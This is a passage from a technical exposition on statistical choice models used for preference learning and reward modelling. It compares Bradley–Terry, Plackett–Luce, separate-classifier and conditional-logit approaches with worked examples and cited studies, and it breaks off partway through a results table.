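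When preferences are nearly certain, small changes in their probabilities can greatly change a choice model's prediction for two answers that nobody compared. Suppose A beats the bleach answer C in 99% of comparisons, B beats C in 98%, and nobody compares A with B. The odds are 99 to 1 and 49 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats B with probability 99/(99+49), or 0.67. If training instead gives A a 0.9999 chance of beating C, the prediction for A against B rises to 0.995. If it gives A a 0.9801 chance, the prediction falls to 0.50. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives this example and proves that the problem affects a broad class of models based on differences in utility, including Bradley–Terry. Almost any decent answer beats the bleach answer, so a researcher learns little from such comparisons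 about which decent answer is better.

Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the same effect in the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training it with DPO on invented preferences about animals. In one set of training data, dogs beat birds 99% of the time and dogs were never compared with cats. The researchers varied how often birds beat cats, from 0 to 100% of the time. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some of these jumps occurred where the theory does not predict them, and the researchers suspect that the chatbot's existing biases and difficulties in optimisation contributed.

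Most reward models could not rely on chains of comparisons, because people compare answers only with other answers to the same prompt. A single function links the prompts by computing every utility from the text. If people prefer concise answers about stains, the model can apply that preference to recipes. Choices by the same people can provide a similar link. Negahban and colleagues give the example of a shop whose customers never compare a car with a watch. If a few underlying tastes drive both kinds of purchase, a customer's choice of car still helps to predict their choice of watch.

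Shared features help only if they vary within menus. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give an example in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* of two options with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). No number of comparisons between these options can reveal the weight of the first feature, because it has the same value for both. Similarly, if both answers on every menu are polite, people's picks don't show how much they value politeness, so the model's score for a rude answer is a guess.

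Guesses like this are dangerous when a developer uses the scores to choose among answers, because an option that people have rarely compared can get a high score by luck. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which the option with the highest estimated utility falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. In their example, subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score makes the shortfall shrink as the data grow.

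### Rankings as repeated picks

Instead of picking one answer, a person can rank them all. The Plackett–Luce model treats the ranking as a series of picks. The person picks the best option on the menu, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. The probability of ranking A first, B second and C third is

$$\frac{\exp(u_A)}{\exp(u_A)+\exp(u_B)+\exp(u_C)}\times\frac{\exp(u_B)}{\exp(u_B)+\exp(u_C)} = 0.665\times 0.731 = 0.486$$

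A researcher can therefore enter a ranking of $K$ options as $K-1$ menus and fit it with the same software used for picks. The ranking's gradient is the sum of the menus' gradients, which here is +0.335 for A, +0.024 for B and −0.359 for C.

Multiplying the two probabilities doesn't require the labels to be independent, because the second probability is already conditional on A's removal from the menu. The model does rely on IIA, so it assumes that removing A doesn't change the odds between B and C.

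The model also assumes that people rank options from best to worst. Some may instead discard the worst option first. If they discard options with probabilities proportional to $\exp(-u)$, they produce the ranking A, C, B 21.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for people with the same utilities who start with the best.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Many developers split each ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model. The ranking A, B, C becomes three results: A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C. A ranking of $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. If people rank according to Plackett–Luce, each pair considered separately follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same utilities, so this method estimates those utilities.

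The pairs are not independent, however. All three results come from one ranking, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Three independent votes with the same utilities would form a cycle (such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A) 12.7% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true utilities, and that fitting whole rankings is more efficient when there are many rankings. Standard large-sample formulas give the size of the gain. The table assumes that the Plackett–Luce model holds and that the answers are equally attractive. It gives the number of independent votes, each on a random pair of the same answers, that would provide as much information as one ranking.

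| Answers ranked | Pairs | Equivalent independent votes | Extra rankings needed if split | True standard error ÷ estimate that treats pairs as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% | 1.15 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% | 1.29 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 14% | 1.83 |

Splitting loses little accuracy here. The larger danger is overconfidence, because a researcher who counts 36 pairs as 36 votes will underestimate the standard errors by almost half. The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors, which allows for any correlation among pairs from the same menu. Utting and colleagues did this when they compared each speaker's ending with every alternative for the same sentence.

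Dependence between pairs also caused trouble in training InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked people to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because it trained on each answer several times, once for every pair containing it. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses. The model then had to score each answer only once, and it predicted unseen comparisons better. Averaging also stops a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. But the loss is still a sum over pairs, so batching does not make them independent.

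### Recent comparisons of rankings and pairs

Theorists have since studied how much longer rankings help. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse an algorithm that chooses which options to show next, favouring menus about which it is most uncertain. After $T$ rankings of $K$ options described by $d$ features, their bound on how far the system's eventual choices fall short of the best ones is, for large $T$, roughly proportional to

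$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}}$$

Ranking eight options instead of two therefore halves the bound. Earlier bounds stayed the same or got worse as menus grew. Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can make the worst-case shortfall shrink faster than $d/(K\sqrt{T})$, so the benefit of longer rankings could be larger than they established. Negahban and colleagues found that ranking $k$ items reduces the number of rankings needed by a factor of about $k$. This finding and Lee and colleagues' upper bound both suggest that the value of a ranking grows roughly in proportion to its length, although the number of pairs it contains grows roughly with the square of its length.

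Lee and colleagues obtain the same leading term in the bound whether they fit whole rankings or pairs. Fitting pairs did better in their simulations, but they attribute this to approximation errors in the whole-ranking version, which has to average over possible rankings when it selects a menu. The result is therefore not evidence that pairs give a better fit to the same data. They then tested only the pairs version on two datasets of real questions and answers, where longer rankings again helped. A reward model supplied those rankings, so the test does not show how well people rank long menus. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options.

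Xu and Kankanhalli argue that longer rankings make preference models more robust. They measure the range of probabilities over which a small change in one probability causes a larger change in another, and prove that this range is smaller in the Plackett–Luce model with three or more options than in the Bradley–Terry model. For changes that at least double in size, the range covers 7.4% of possible values in the Bradley–Terry model and less than 4.2% in the Plackett–Luce model. But the theorem compares the probability of a whole ranking with the probability of a single pair. With the same utilities, the two models make the same prediction for A against B, and it is equally sensitive in both. Longer rankings are more likely to help by including direct comparisons of A with B, but Xu and Kankanhalli's experiments do not test this because they used only pairs.

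The most direct test of the two ways of fitting is in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* by Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), who trained simulated robot arms to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five images at a time by progress on the task. Some reward models learned from whole rankings and others from the pairs within them, with the same number of requests to GPT-5.6 Luna. Training on pairs gave the higher average success rate in six of the nine comparisons. The largest difference favored whole rankings, which had a 26% success rate compared with 7% for pairs when pressing the button with five images. No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The study could not have detected an advantage of a few percentage points, because it had only five training runs per method and success rates ranged from 0 to 100% between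 runs of the same method.

### Sampling from very large menus

A person choosing where to live may have thousands of homes to consider, and computing the normaliser for each such choice is expensive. In *Modelling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978), McFadden showed that a researcher can fit the model to a small sample of the menu instead. The sample $D$ must include the option that the person picked. Let $\pi(D\mid i)$ be the probability of drawing this sample if the person picked $i$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the pick was $i$, given the sample, is

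$$P(i\mid D)=\frac{P(i,M)\,\pi(D\mid i)}{\sum_{j\in D}P(j,M)\,\pi(D\mid j)}=\frac{\exp(u_i+\log\pi(D\mid i))}{\sum_{j\in D}\exp(u_j+\log\pi(D\mid j))}$$

The normaliser of the full menu appears in every $P(j,M)$, so it cancels. This leaves the Luce rule on the sample, with a correction added to each utility. It must be possible to draw the same sample whichever of its options was picked, because otherwise some option's correction would be the logarithm of zero.

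If the researcher draws the unpicked options uniformly at random, the correction is the same for every option and also cancels. It matters when some options are more likely to enter the sample than others. If each unpicked option $j$ enters independently with probability $q_j$, the correction is $-\log q_j$ plus a constant. Suppose homes A and B are equally attractive, with $q_A=0.5$ and $q_B=0.05$. B seldom enters a sample unless someone picks it, so in samples that contain both homes, people will have picked B ten times as often as A. Without the correction, the researcher would overestimate B's utility relative to A's by $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Separate classifiers trained on sampled rejections need a similar adjustment.

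Fitting the model to a sample of each menu can greatly reduce computation while losing little information. If the options are nearly equal in utility, a uniform sample of 10 from a menu of 1,000 retains about 90% of the information about the feature weights. The loss is greater when most options are obviously poor, because a small sample may contain no good alternative to the chosen option.

The correction is also relevant to the study of sentence endings, because a language model tends to generate probable endings. Utting and colleagues treat the generated endings as the whole menu. But if the true menu is every ending the speaker could have used, the correction depends on how likely the model was to generate each one. That likelihood is closely related to surprisal, so leaving out the correction could bias the effect they set out to measure.

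McFadden's method relies on IIA. The normaliser cancels because, under the Luce rule, the odds between two sampled options depend only on their own utilities. In a nested logit, the odds between a flat and a house can depend on how many other attractive flats and houses are available. Leaving most of them out of the sample changes those odds, so the researcher also has to estimate what the missing options would have contributed to each group.

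## Fitting a separate classifier to each option, and what it estimates

A separate classifier has no normaliser, so a researcher who uses one never has to add up or sample a large menu. The researcher fits a logistic regression to one row per option, with $y=1$ for a pick and $y=0$ otherwise. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in M_n}\Bigl[y_{n,j}\log\sigma(u_j)+(1-y_{n,j})\log\bigl(1-\sigma(u_j)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

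If every option has its own free utility, this amounts to fitting one tiny classifier per option. If a neural network computes the utilities from the text, the options share one classifier, but it still scores each row independently of the others. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, notes in a footnote that this approach reduces the problem to ordinary binary regression, but does not model the whole distribution and may lose efficiency. With preference data, a more serious problem is that the fitted utilities can put the options in the wrong order, however much data the researcher collects.

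The problem starts with the gradient, which ignores the other options on the menu. For one row, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the utility is $y_j-\sigma(u_j)$. In the wine-stain example, suppose A, B and the bleach answer have utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and a person picks B. The classifier's gradient for B is +0.5 whatever the alternatives were. In a choice model, it is +0.731 if B beat only A and +0.269 if B beat only the bleach answer, because beating a strong option is better evidence of quality than beating a weak one.

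### Convergence to the win rate

Suppose option $i$ appears on $n_i$ menus and people pick it $k_i$ times. If the option has its own utility, the gradients from its rows add up to $k_i-n_i\sigma(u_i)$. Training stops when this is zero, so

$$\sigma(\hat u_i)=\frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

The classifier's output is the win rate, and the fitted utility $\hat u_i$ is the log-odds of the win rate. To see what determines it, write $v_i=\exp(u_i)$ for the option's weight in the Luce rule and $R$ for the total weight of its rivals on a menu. If people follow the Luce rule, then as the data grow the win rate approaches

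$$w_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{v_i}{v_i+R}\right]$$

where the average runs over the menus that contained option $i$. The win rate therefore depends on the option's own appeal and on the company it kept. An option can have a high win rate because it is good or because its rivals were bad, and the classifier has no means of telling these apart.

Exactly one label per menu is positive, so the labels are not independent, but that does not cause this problem. The gradient is a sum over rows, and correlation between the terms of a sum does not change its expectation, so the classifier still estimates win rates correctly. Wrongly assuming independence does affect the standard errors when rows from one menu share weights, and it leads people to read the fitted utilities as if they described a choice.

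A model with few weights may be unable to match every option's win rate. Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, shows that the maximum likelihood estimate then converges to a "least false" value, which minimises a weighted average of the distances between the fitted curve and the true one. For a picked/not-picked classifier, the true curve gives the win rate of options with given features. A larger network fits these win rates more closely, but this does not bring it closer to the utilities.

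### A case where the classifier reverses the order

Suppose four new options, A, B, a strong option S and a weak option W, have weights of 4, 2, 16 and 1. People always see A beside S, and pick it 4/(4+16) of the time, or 20%. They always see B beside W, and pick it 2/(2+1) of the time, or 67%. The classifier gives A a utility of $\log(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$ and B a utility of 0.69. With these utilities, the Luce rule predicts that people would prefer B to A by 8 to 1, but in a direct comparison they would prefer A by 2 to 1.

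With only these data, a choice model cannot compare A with B either, because no chain of comparisons links the two pairs. But the software that fits the choice model can warn the researcher that the estimates are not unique, whereas the classifier returns a confident wrong answer.

Now add comparisons of S with W, which S wins by 16 to 1. The choice model can multiply the odds along the chain from A to S to W to B:

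$$\frac{v_A}{v_B}=\frac{v_A}{v_S}\times\frac{v_S}{v_W}\times\frac{v_W}{v_B}=\frac{1}{4}\times 16\times\frac{1}{2}=2$$

The new data do not help the classifier, since they contain no rows for A or B. The table gives the results for equal numbers of comparisons in each of the three pairs, with the choice model's zero point set at W.

| Option | Rivals | Win rate | Classifier utility | Choice-model utility |
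|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | A, W | 87% | 1.91 | 2.77 |
| A | S | 20% | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| B | W | 67% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| W | B, S | 20% | −1.41 | 0 |

The classifier gives A and W almost the same score, although people would prefer A to W by 4 to 1. Collecting more votes on the same pairs would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

A classifier can also get the direction of a feature's effect wrong. Suppose A and B are the same answer with and without a citation, so the citation doubles the answer's weight. If answers with citations mostly appear beside strong rivals, a classifier can learn that a citation makes an answer worse. In the example, it would estimate that the citation divides the odds of the answer being picked by 8.

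### When the rivals are random

The reversal depends on A and B having faced different opposition. If every option's rivals come at random from the same distribution, $R$ varies from menu to menu in the same way for every option. For any fixed $R$, the fraction $v/(v+R)$ rises with $v$, so its average over $R$ does too. An option with a higher utility therefore has a higher win rate, and the classifier gets the order right.

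This argument relies on the pool of options being large. In a small pool, A and B compete against slightly different options, because A can appear against B but not against itself. The order is still right if every menu of a given size is equally likely. On menus with both A and B, the better option is more likely to be chosen. Each menu with A but not B can be paired with the menu that has B in A's place, and the better option is more likely to be chosen from its menu than the other is from its own.

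The scale is another matter. Let $p$ be the option's chance of a pick on one menu. Under the Luce rule, its derivative with respect to the utility $u$ is $p(1-p)$, and averaging this over menus gives $w(1-w)-\mathrm{Var}(p)$. The fitted utility is $\hat u=\log[w/(1-w)]$, whose derivative with respect to $w$ is $1/[w(1-w)]$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{d\hat u}{du}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{w(1-w)}$$

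This lies between 0 and 1, so the fitted utilities are closer together than the true ones, and more so when the strength of the rivals varies more from menu to menu. Suppose each menu is a pair, and the rival has a utility of −2 in half the menus and 2 in the other half. Options with true utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 then get fitted utilities of 0, 0.45, 1.05 and 1.83. The true gaps are all 1, but the fitted gaps are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.78, so multiplying by a constant would not restore the true gaps. In a direct comparison, the option with utility 1 beats the option with utility 0 with probability 0.731, but the fitted utilities imply a probability of 0.611.

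If everyone sees the same menu, the scale is wrong in the other direction and stretches the gaps between options. For the three wine-stain answers, the win rates are the choice probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and their log-odds are 0.69, −1.13 and −2.31. The gap between A and B grows from 1 to 1.81, and the gap between B and C from 1 to 1.19. The gaps grow because A competes against B and C, while C competes against A and B, so the best option faces the weakest rivals.

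A developer who only wants the best of several answers to one prompt needs their order but not the scale, which is one reason classifier-based reward models can compete with Bradley–Terry models and sometimes beat them. A developer can easily randomise each answer's opponents by sampling all the answers from one chatbot and shuffling them into menus. The opponents are no longer random when someone chooses the menus on purpose. An algorithm that favours uncertain comparisons, like the one Lee and colleagues analyse, will tend to match options of similar strength. If a leaderboard matched chatbots perfectly by strength, each would win half its contests and the win rates would contain no information about quality.

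### The condition on the normaliser

The squeeze disappears if $R$ never varies, because $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is then zero. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove a related result for language models, which predict the next word $y$ from the preceding text, or context, $x$. The menu is the whole vocabulary, and the probability of a word is

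$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(u(x,y))}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the normaliser for that context. To avoid computing it, developers often draw $K$ "noise" words at random from a known distribution $q$ and train the model to tell the real next word from the noise. Let $s(x,y)$ be the model's score for a word and $\bar s(x,y)=s(x,y)-\log q(y)$ the same score corrected for how often the word appears as noise.

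Ma and Collins compare two losses. In the ranking loss, the real word $y_0$ competes with the noise words $y_1,\dots,y_K$:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\bar s(x,y_0))}{\sum_{k=0}^{K}\exp(\bar s(x,y_k))}$$

This is the Luce rule on a sampled menu, with the kind of correction that McFadden used for residential choice. In the binary loss, each word is a separate row with the label "real" or "noise", and the model's probability of "real" is

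$$g(x,y)=\frac{\exp(\bar s(x,y)-\gamma)}{\exp(\bar s(x,y)-\gamma)+K}$$

where $\gamma$ is one adjustable constant for the whole dataset.

The theorem concerns consistency, meaning that the estimates converge to the truth as the data grow. The ranking loss is consistent whenever some setting of the model's weights gives the correct probabilities, even with a single noise word per example. Ma and Collins prove that the binary loss is consistent under the further condition that $Z(x)$ is the same in every context, and they give an example where it is inconsistent without that condition.

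A short calculation explains the extra condition. In context $x$, the word $y$ turns up as the real word at a rate of $p(y\mid x)$ and as noise at a rate of $Kq(y)$. The correct probability of "real" is therefore $p(y\mid x)/[p(y\mid x)+Kq(y)]$. Setting $g$ equal to this gives

$$s(x,y)-\gamma=\log p(y\mid x)=u(x,y)-\log Z(x)$$

Under the binary loss, the score has to include $-\log Z(x)$. The single constant $\gamma$ can supply this term only if $Z(x)$ is the same for every context. If $Z(x)$ varies, a sufficiently flexible model can learn the term, but this is hard for a small model because there is one constraint per context and the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. The ranking loss doesn't require the term, because $\log Z(x)$ shifts every score in a context equally and cancels.

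The counterexample has two equally common contexts and two possible words. In the first context, the words have weights 1 and 3, so the normaliser is 4 and their probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. In the second, both words have weight 3, so the normaliser is 6 and each has probability 1/2. The model has one adjustable weight for the first word in the first context and another shared by the other three combinations of word and context. Each noise word is equally likely to be either of the two words.

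The binary loss fits the first weight to the probability 1/4. It fits the shared weight to the average of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, which is 7/12. In the first context, the estimated odds between the words are therefore 1/4 to 7/12, or 3 to 7, while the ranking loss recovers the true odds of 1 to 3.

In preference data, the two contexts correspond to two menus, and the mistake is averaging an option's success over different rivals. A plain picked/not-picked classifier makes a different numerical error on the same menus. Training against random noise words makes the score approximate the logarithm of a probability, so win rates of 1/4 and 7/12 give a ratio of 3 to 7. The plain classifier is trained against the real rivals, so its score approximates the logarithm of the odds. The same win rates then become odds of 1/3 and 7/5, which give a ratio of 5 to 21. The true ratio lies between these two estimates.

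When the binary and ranking losses each meet their own condition, their estimates approach the accuracy of maximum likelihood on the full menu as $K$ grows. The bound on the remaining gap in mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ for the binary loss and $1/\sqrt{K}$ for the ranking loss.

### What happened in the experiments

Ma and Collins first simulated choices among 100 labels from a model with four features and a normaliser that varied with the context. The ranking loss approached the accuracy of full maximum likelihood as the number of noise labels rose, and with a large sample only a few noise labels were needed.

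The binary loss was consistent only when each context had its own extra parameter. With 16,000 observations and 32 noise labels, its error then grew as the number of contexts rose from 100 to 400, because the same data had to fit more parameters. The error of the ranking loss did not depend on the number of contexts. The binary loss did much worse without the extra parameters. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones, was then 0.19 with 100 contexts and 0.26 with 400.

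The binary loss did better on real text. Ma and Collins trained neural networks of three sizes on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured perplexity on unseen text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The table gives the results with 1,600 noise words. In the last three columns, training included a penalty that pushed the normaliser towards 1 in every context.

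| Units per layer | Full likelihood | Ranking | Binary | Full, penalty | Ranking, penalty | Binary, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 111.5 | 110.6 | 104.8 | 105.4 | 105.4 | 104.8 |
| 650 | 82.7 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| 1,500 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 75.7 |

Without the penalty, the binary loss did better than the ranking loss in 11 of the 12 combinations of network size and number of noise words. Ma and Collins infer that the networks were flexible enough to account for the normaliser, at least approximately. With the penalty, the ranking loss did better for the two larger networks and slightly worse for the smallest.

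Flexibility probably explains only part of the binary loss's advantage, which was largest in the smallest network, where the normaliser should have been hardest to absorb. In that network, the penalty alone improved full maximum likelihood by 6.1 points, nearly as much as the 6.7 points gained by switching to the binary loss. Holding the normaliser steady seems to have helped in itself, perhaps by limiting overfitting, and the binary loss apparently did this as a side effect.

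Later researchers have treated the theorem as a reason to choose the ranking loss when the normaliser will inevitably vary. In *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022) modelled how a robot's or game character's situation changes after each action. The normaliser in this model depends on the situation and the action, so they used the ranking loss to learn the model's features.

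A reward model takes both the prompt and the answer as input, so a classifier with enough capacity can learn how strong the competing answers usually are for each prompt. This removes the part of the problem that comes from differences between prompts, but not the part that comes from differences between menus for the same prompt, because the classifier's input doesn't include the other answers on the menu.

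### One intercept per menu

If the classifier errs because it ignores how strong the rival options are, an obvious fix is to give each menu an intercept $a_n$, which can be low when the rivals are strong, and to model the probability of picking option $j$ as $\sigma(u_j+a_n)$. This puts the options in a sensible order, but when each menu has two options, it exactly doubles every estimated difference in utility.

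To see why, take a pair in which a person picked $i$ over $j$. Its two rows contribute

$$\log\sigma(u_i+a)+\log\bigl(1-\sigma(u_j+a)\bigr)$$

to the log-likelihood. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $1-\sigma(u_i+a)-\sigma(u_j+a)$, so at the best intercept the two predicted probabilities sum to one. That happens when $u_i+a=-(u_j+a)$, which gives $a=-(u_i+u_j)/2$. Substituting this back turns the contribution into

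$$2\log\sigma\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{2}\right)$$

The Bradley–Terry model would contribute $\log\sigma(u_i-u_j)$. The factor of 2 in front does not affect where the maximum lies, but the division by 2 inside does, so the classifier with intercepts fits differences twice as large as those that maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

Its predictions for the pairs in the data are still correct, since the intercept halves the difference again. The error appears when a researcher uses the fitted utilities outside the model. If the true difference is 1, A beats B with probability 0.731, but putting the fitted difference of 2 into the Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.881. The curvature of the expression above also shows that the software's reported standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so effects look about 41% more significant than they are.

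Epidemiologists meet the same problem in studies that match each patient with a similar healthy person. Breslow and Day derive the doubling in *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, and credit it to Andersen (1973). Doubling the log odds ratio squares the odds ratio, so a true ratio of 2 tends to come out as 4. One of their examples compares women who had endometrial cancer with matched controls. In 29 pairs only the patient had taken oestrogens, and in 3 pairs only the control had. The correct estimate of the odds ratio is 29/3, or 9.7. Fitting an intercept for every pair would give 93.

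More pairs would not help, because each new pair brings a new intercept that the model must estimate from only two rows. Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem. *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models* (Greene, 2004) measured the resulting bias in simulated groups of yes/no data with a true coefficient of 1. The average estimate was 2.02 with two observations per group, 1.38 with five, 1.16 with ten and 1.07 with twenty. Raising the number of groups from 100 to 1,000 did not reduce the bias.

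Greene's groups could contain any number of yeses, but a similar calculation applies when a person picks exactly one of $K$ options. It shows that when the options are nearly equal, the intercepts inflate small differences by a factor of about $K/(K-1)$, which is 2 for pairs, 1.5 for menus of three and 1.11 for menus of ten. When the options are further apart, the inflation is uneven. In the wine-stain menu, for example, one gap grew by 81% and the other by 19%.

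For pairs, rescaling corrects the estimates. Abrevaya (1997), in *The equivalence of two estimators of the fixed-effects logit model*, proves that the rescaled estimates are exactly those of the conditional logit, which maximizes the Luce likelihood. For larger menus, Breslow and Day recommend using the conditional likelihood from the start. It conditions on the number of positive labels in each set, which cancels the intercept. With one pick per menu, this conditional likelihood is the Luce likelihood, so the corrected classifier is a choice model.

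An intercept for each prompt is safer than one for each menu if people judge many menus for the same prompt, because the number of rows used to estimate each intercept can grow. It corresponds to the extra parameter per context in Ma and Collins's simulations. But it adjusts only for the average strength of the competing answers on that prompt, so an answer that happened to be compared with the strongest ones would still be scored too low.

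### Rescaling the probabilities

Another common repair leaves the training alone and divides each output by the sum over the menu:

$$P(j,M)=\frac{\sigma(\hat u_j)}{\sum_{k\in M}\sigma(\hat u_k)}$$

The probabilities now sum to one, but this is Luce's formula with $\sigma(\hat u_j)$ as the weight of option $j$. The odds between two options are the ratio of their sigmoids on every menu, so IIA holds again. The same is true of any method that turns each option's score into a positive number without using the rest of the menu and then divides by the total. Normalizing separate classifiers this way therefore does not avoid IIA, and it produces a Luce model whose weights were fitted with the wrong loss.

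How wrong the weights are depends on the menus in the training data. If everyone saw the same menu, each option's win rate is its choice probability, which is proportional to its true weight, so rescaling undoes the stretching. For example, rescaling the wine-stain win rates of 0.665 and 0.245 gives a 73.1% chance that A would beat B without the bleach answer, which is correct under the Luce rule.

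When the options face different rivals, rescaling cannot recover the information lost in training. In the example with S and W, A and B have win rates of 20% and 67%, so rescaling gives A a 0.20/0.87, or 23%, chance of beating B, while the true chance is 67%.

### Separate regressions against a baseline

Separate logistic regressions can recover the utilities of a choice model if the researcher selects the rows differently. Begg and Gray (1984), in *Calculation of polychotomous logistic regression parameters using individualized regressions*, studied a method that compares every option with one baseline. To estimate the utility of option $i$, the researcher keeps only the rows in which people picked $i$ or the baseline and fits an ordinary logistic regression to them.

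The method works because of IIA. Among people who picked either option $i$ or the baseline 0, the Luce rule gives

$$P(i\mid i\text{ or }0)=\frac{\exp(u_i)}{\exp(u_i)+\exp(u_0)}=\sigma(u_i-u_0)$$

Each regression uses only the records of people who picked either its option or the baseline. If 50 of 100 people pick A, 30 pick B and 20 pick C, and C is the baseline, the regression for A uses 70 records and estimates $\log(50/20)=0.92$. The regression for B uses 50 and estimates $\log(30/20)=0.41$. A choice model gives the same utilities. Fitting a separate picked/not-picked classifier to each option on all 100 records gives A a utility of 0, B −0.85 and C −1.39, which puts A 1.39 above C instead of 0.92. The gap is different because these classifiers compare A's 50 picks with the 50 for other options, and C's 20 picks with the other 80, while the baseline method compares A's picks directly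 with C's.

The method was useful when little software could fit models with several categories. Wijesinha, Begg and Funkenstein (1983) applied it to medical diagnosis from CT scans and showed that $T$ separate regressions give an unbiased analysis of $T+1$ diagnoses. O'Reilly's *Estimation with a Binary Logit Procedure*, an extract from a guide to the statistical package SAS, gives the code, which uses one line per regression to exclude the unwanted categories.

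Begg and Gray found that the separate fits were generally almost as precise as a joint fit for individual coefficients and predicted probabilities, and somewhat less so for tests that combine coefficients from different regressions. The loss of precision is smaller when the baseline is the most common outcome, because each regression then uses most of the records. *Lasso Multinomial Performance Indicators for in-play Basketball Data* (2024) relies on this to rate basketball players with separate regressions. The baseline outcome dominates in those data, and the separate regressions gave accurate ratings with less computation than the joint model.

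These findings concern models in which each category has its own coefficients, but preference models usually apply the same weights to the features of every option. Ševčíková and Raftery (2024), in *Estimation of multinomial logit model using the Begg & Gray approximation*, adapt the method by subtracting the baseline's features from those of the other option in each comparison, stacking the resulting datasets, and fitting one logistic regression with shared weights. A person who picked the baseline appears in the combined data once for every other option, so the standard errors need to account for repeated records.

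Sharing the weights also makes the method less efficient. If all $K$ options are about equally attractive and their features vary independently, then by standard large-sample formulas the stacked regression gets a fraction $4/(K+2)$ of the information that the choice model gets from the same menus. To match the choice model's precision, a researcher would need 25% more menus of three options, or three times as many menus of ten. Most of the loss occurs because the regression uses a non-baseline choice only as a comparison with the baseline, and ignores that the person also chose it over everything else on the menu.

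The method needs a baseline on every menu. Menus of freshly written chatbot answers have no natural baseline, but a "none of these" button provides one. With the button's utility fixed at 0, the researcher can train a classifier on single answers. A picked answer is labeled 1, every answer on a menu where the person pressed the button is labeled 0, and answers that lost to another answer are dropped. In the wine-stain example with an opt-out, 53.4% of people pick A and 19.7% opt out. Among these people, the fraction who pick A is 0.731, which is $\sigma(1)$, so the classifier recovers A's true utility of 1.

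## What experiments comparing the two methods found

In theory, a separate classifier should rank options correctly when their rivals are random, and misrank them when some options face stronger rivals than others. A fair test would change only the loss and keep the menus, the picks and the utility formula the same. Few experiments do this. Many also change the learning algorithm or the data, and some of the largest use no human picks.

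### Picks with random and unequal rivals

The closest thing to a fair test on human choices comes from research on recommender systems. In *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024) asked people online to make 40 choices each from menus of four educational courses. They then varied how five of the courses appeared in the training data. In one comparison, the five appeared either as often as other courses or about three times as often. In another, they appeared with either popular or unpopular rivals. The researchers measured how far each change moved the five courses in a model's ranking of 50, for people whose choices among those 50 courses were not used in training.

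| Method | Five courses shown more often | Five courses given different rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Choice models | Almost no shift | Almost no shift |
| Separate classifier, using the options shown | Almost no shift | Significant shift |
| Most methods with randomly sampled rejections | Up to 17 places | 8 to 10 places |

This result would be expected if the classifier estimates win rates. Showing a course more often adds picks and rejections in proportion, so its win rate stays the same, but giving it weaker rivals adds picks without adding rejections, which raises it. The methods in the last row do worse because they draw their "not picked" examples at random from the catalogue, whether or not the person saw them, so extra showings add picks without adding rejections. For a binary classifier trained this way, showing an option 3.2 times as often at the same win rate raises its score by $\log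 3.2$, or 1.16.

The size of the shifts depends on how strongly the researchers manipulated the menus, so it does not measure how large the problem is in a real product. Krause and colleagues also found no significant differences among the choice models they tried, but they acknowledge that the dataset may have been too small to detect any.

The classifier's disadvantage can disappear when the competing options are chosen at random. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) simulated 500 people choosing among 500 items from random menus of four. Each person made up to 500 choices, following the Luce rule. The table gives the results for three methods that compute utilities with the same formula. The ranking score, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list.

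| Method | Error in probabilities (KL divergence) | Ranking score | Picks predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice model (Luce rule) | 0.028 | 0.996 | 47.7% |
| Separate classifier, using the options shown | 0.028 | 0.996 | 47.7% |
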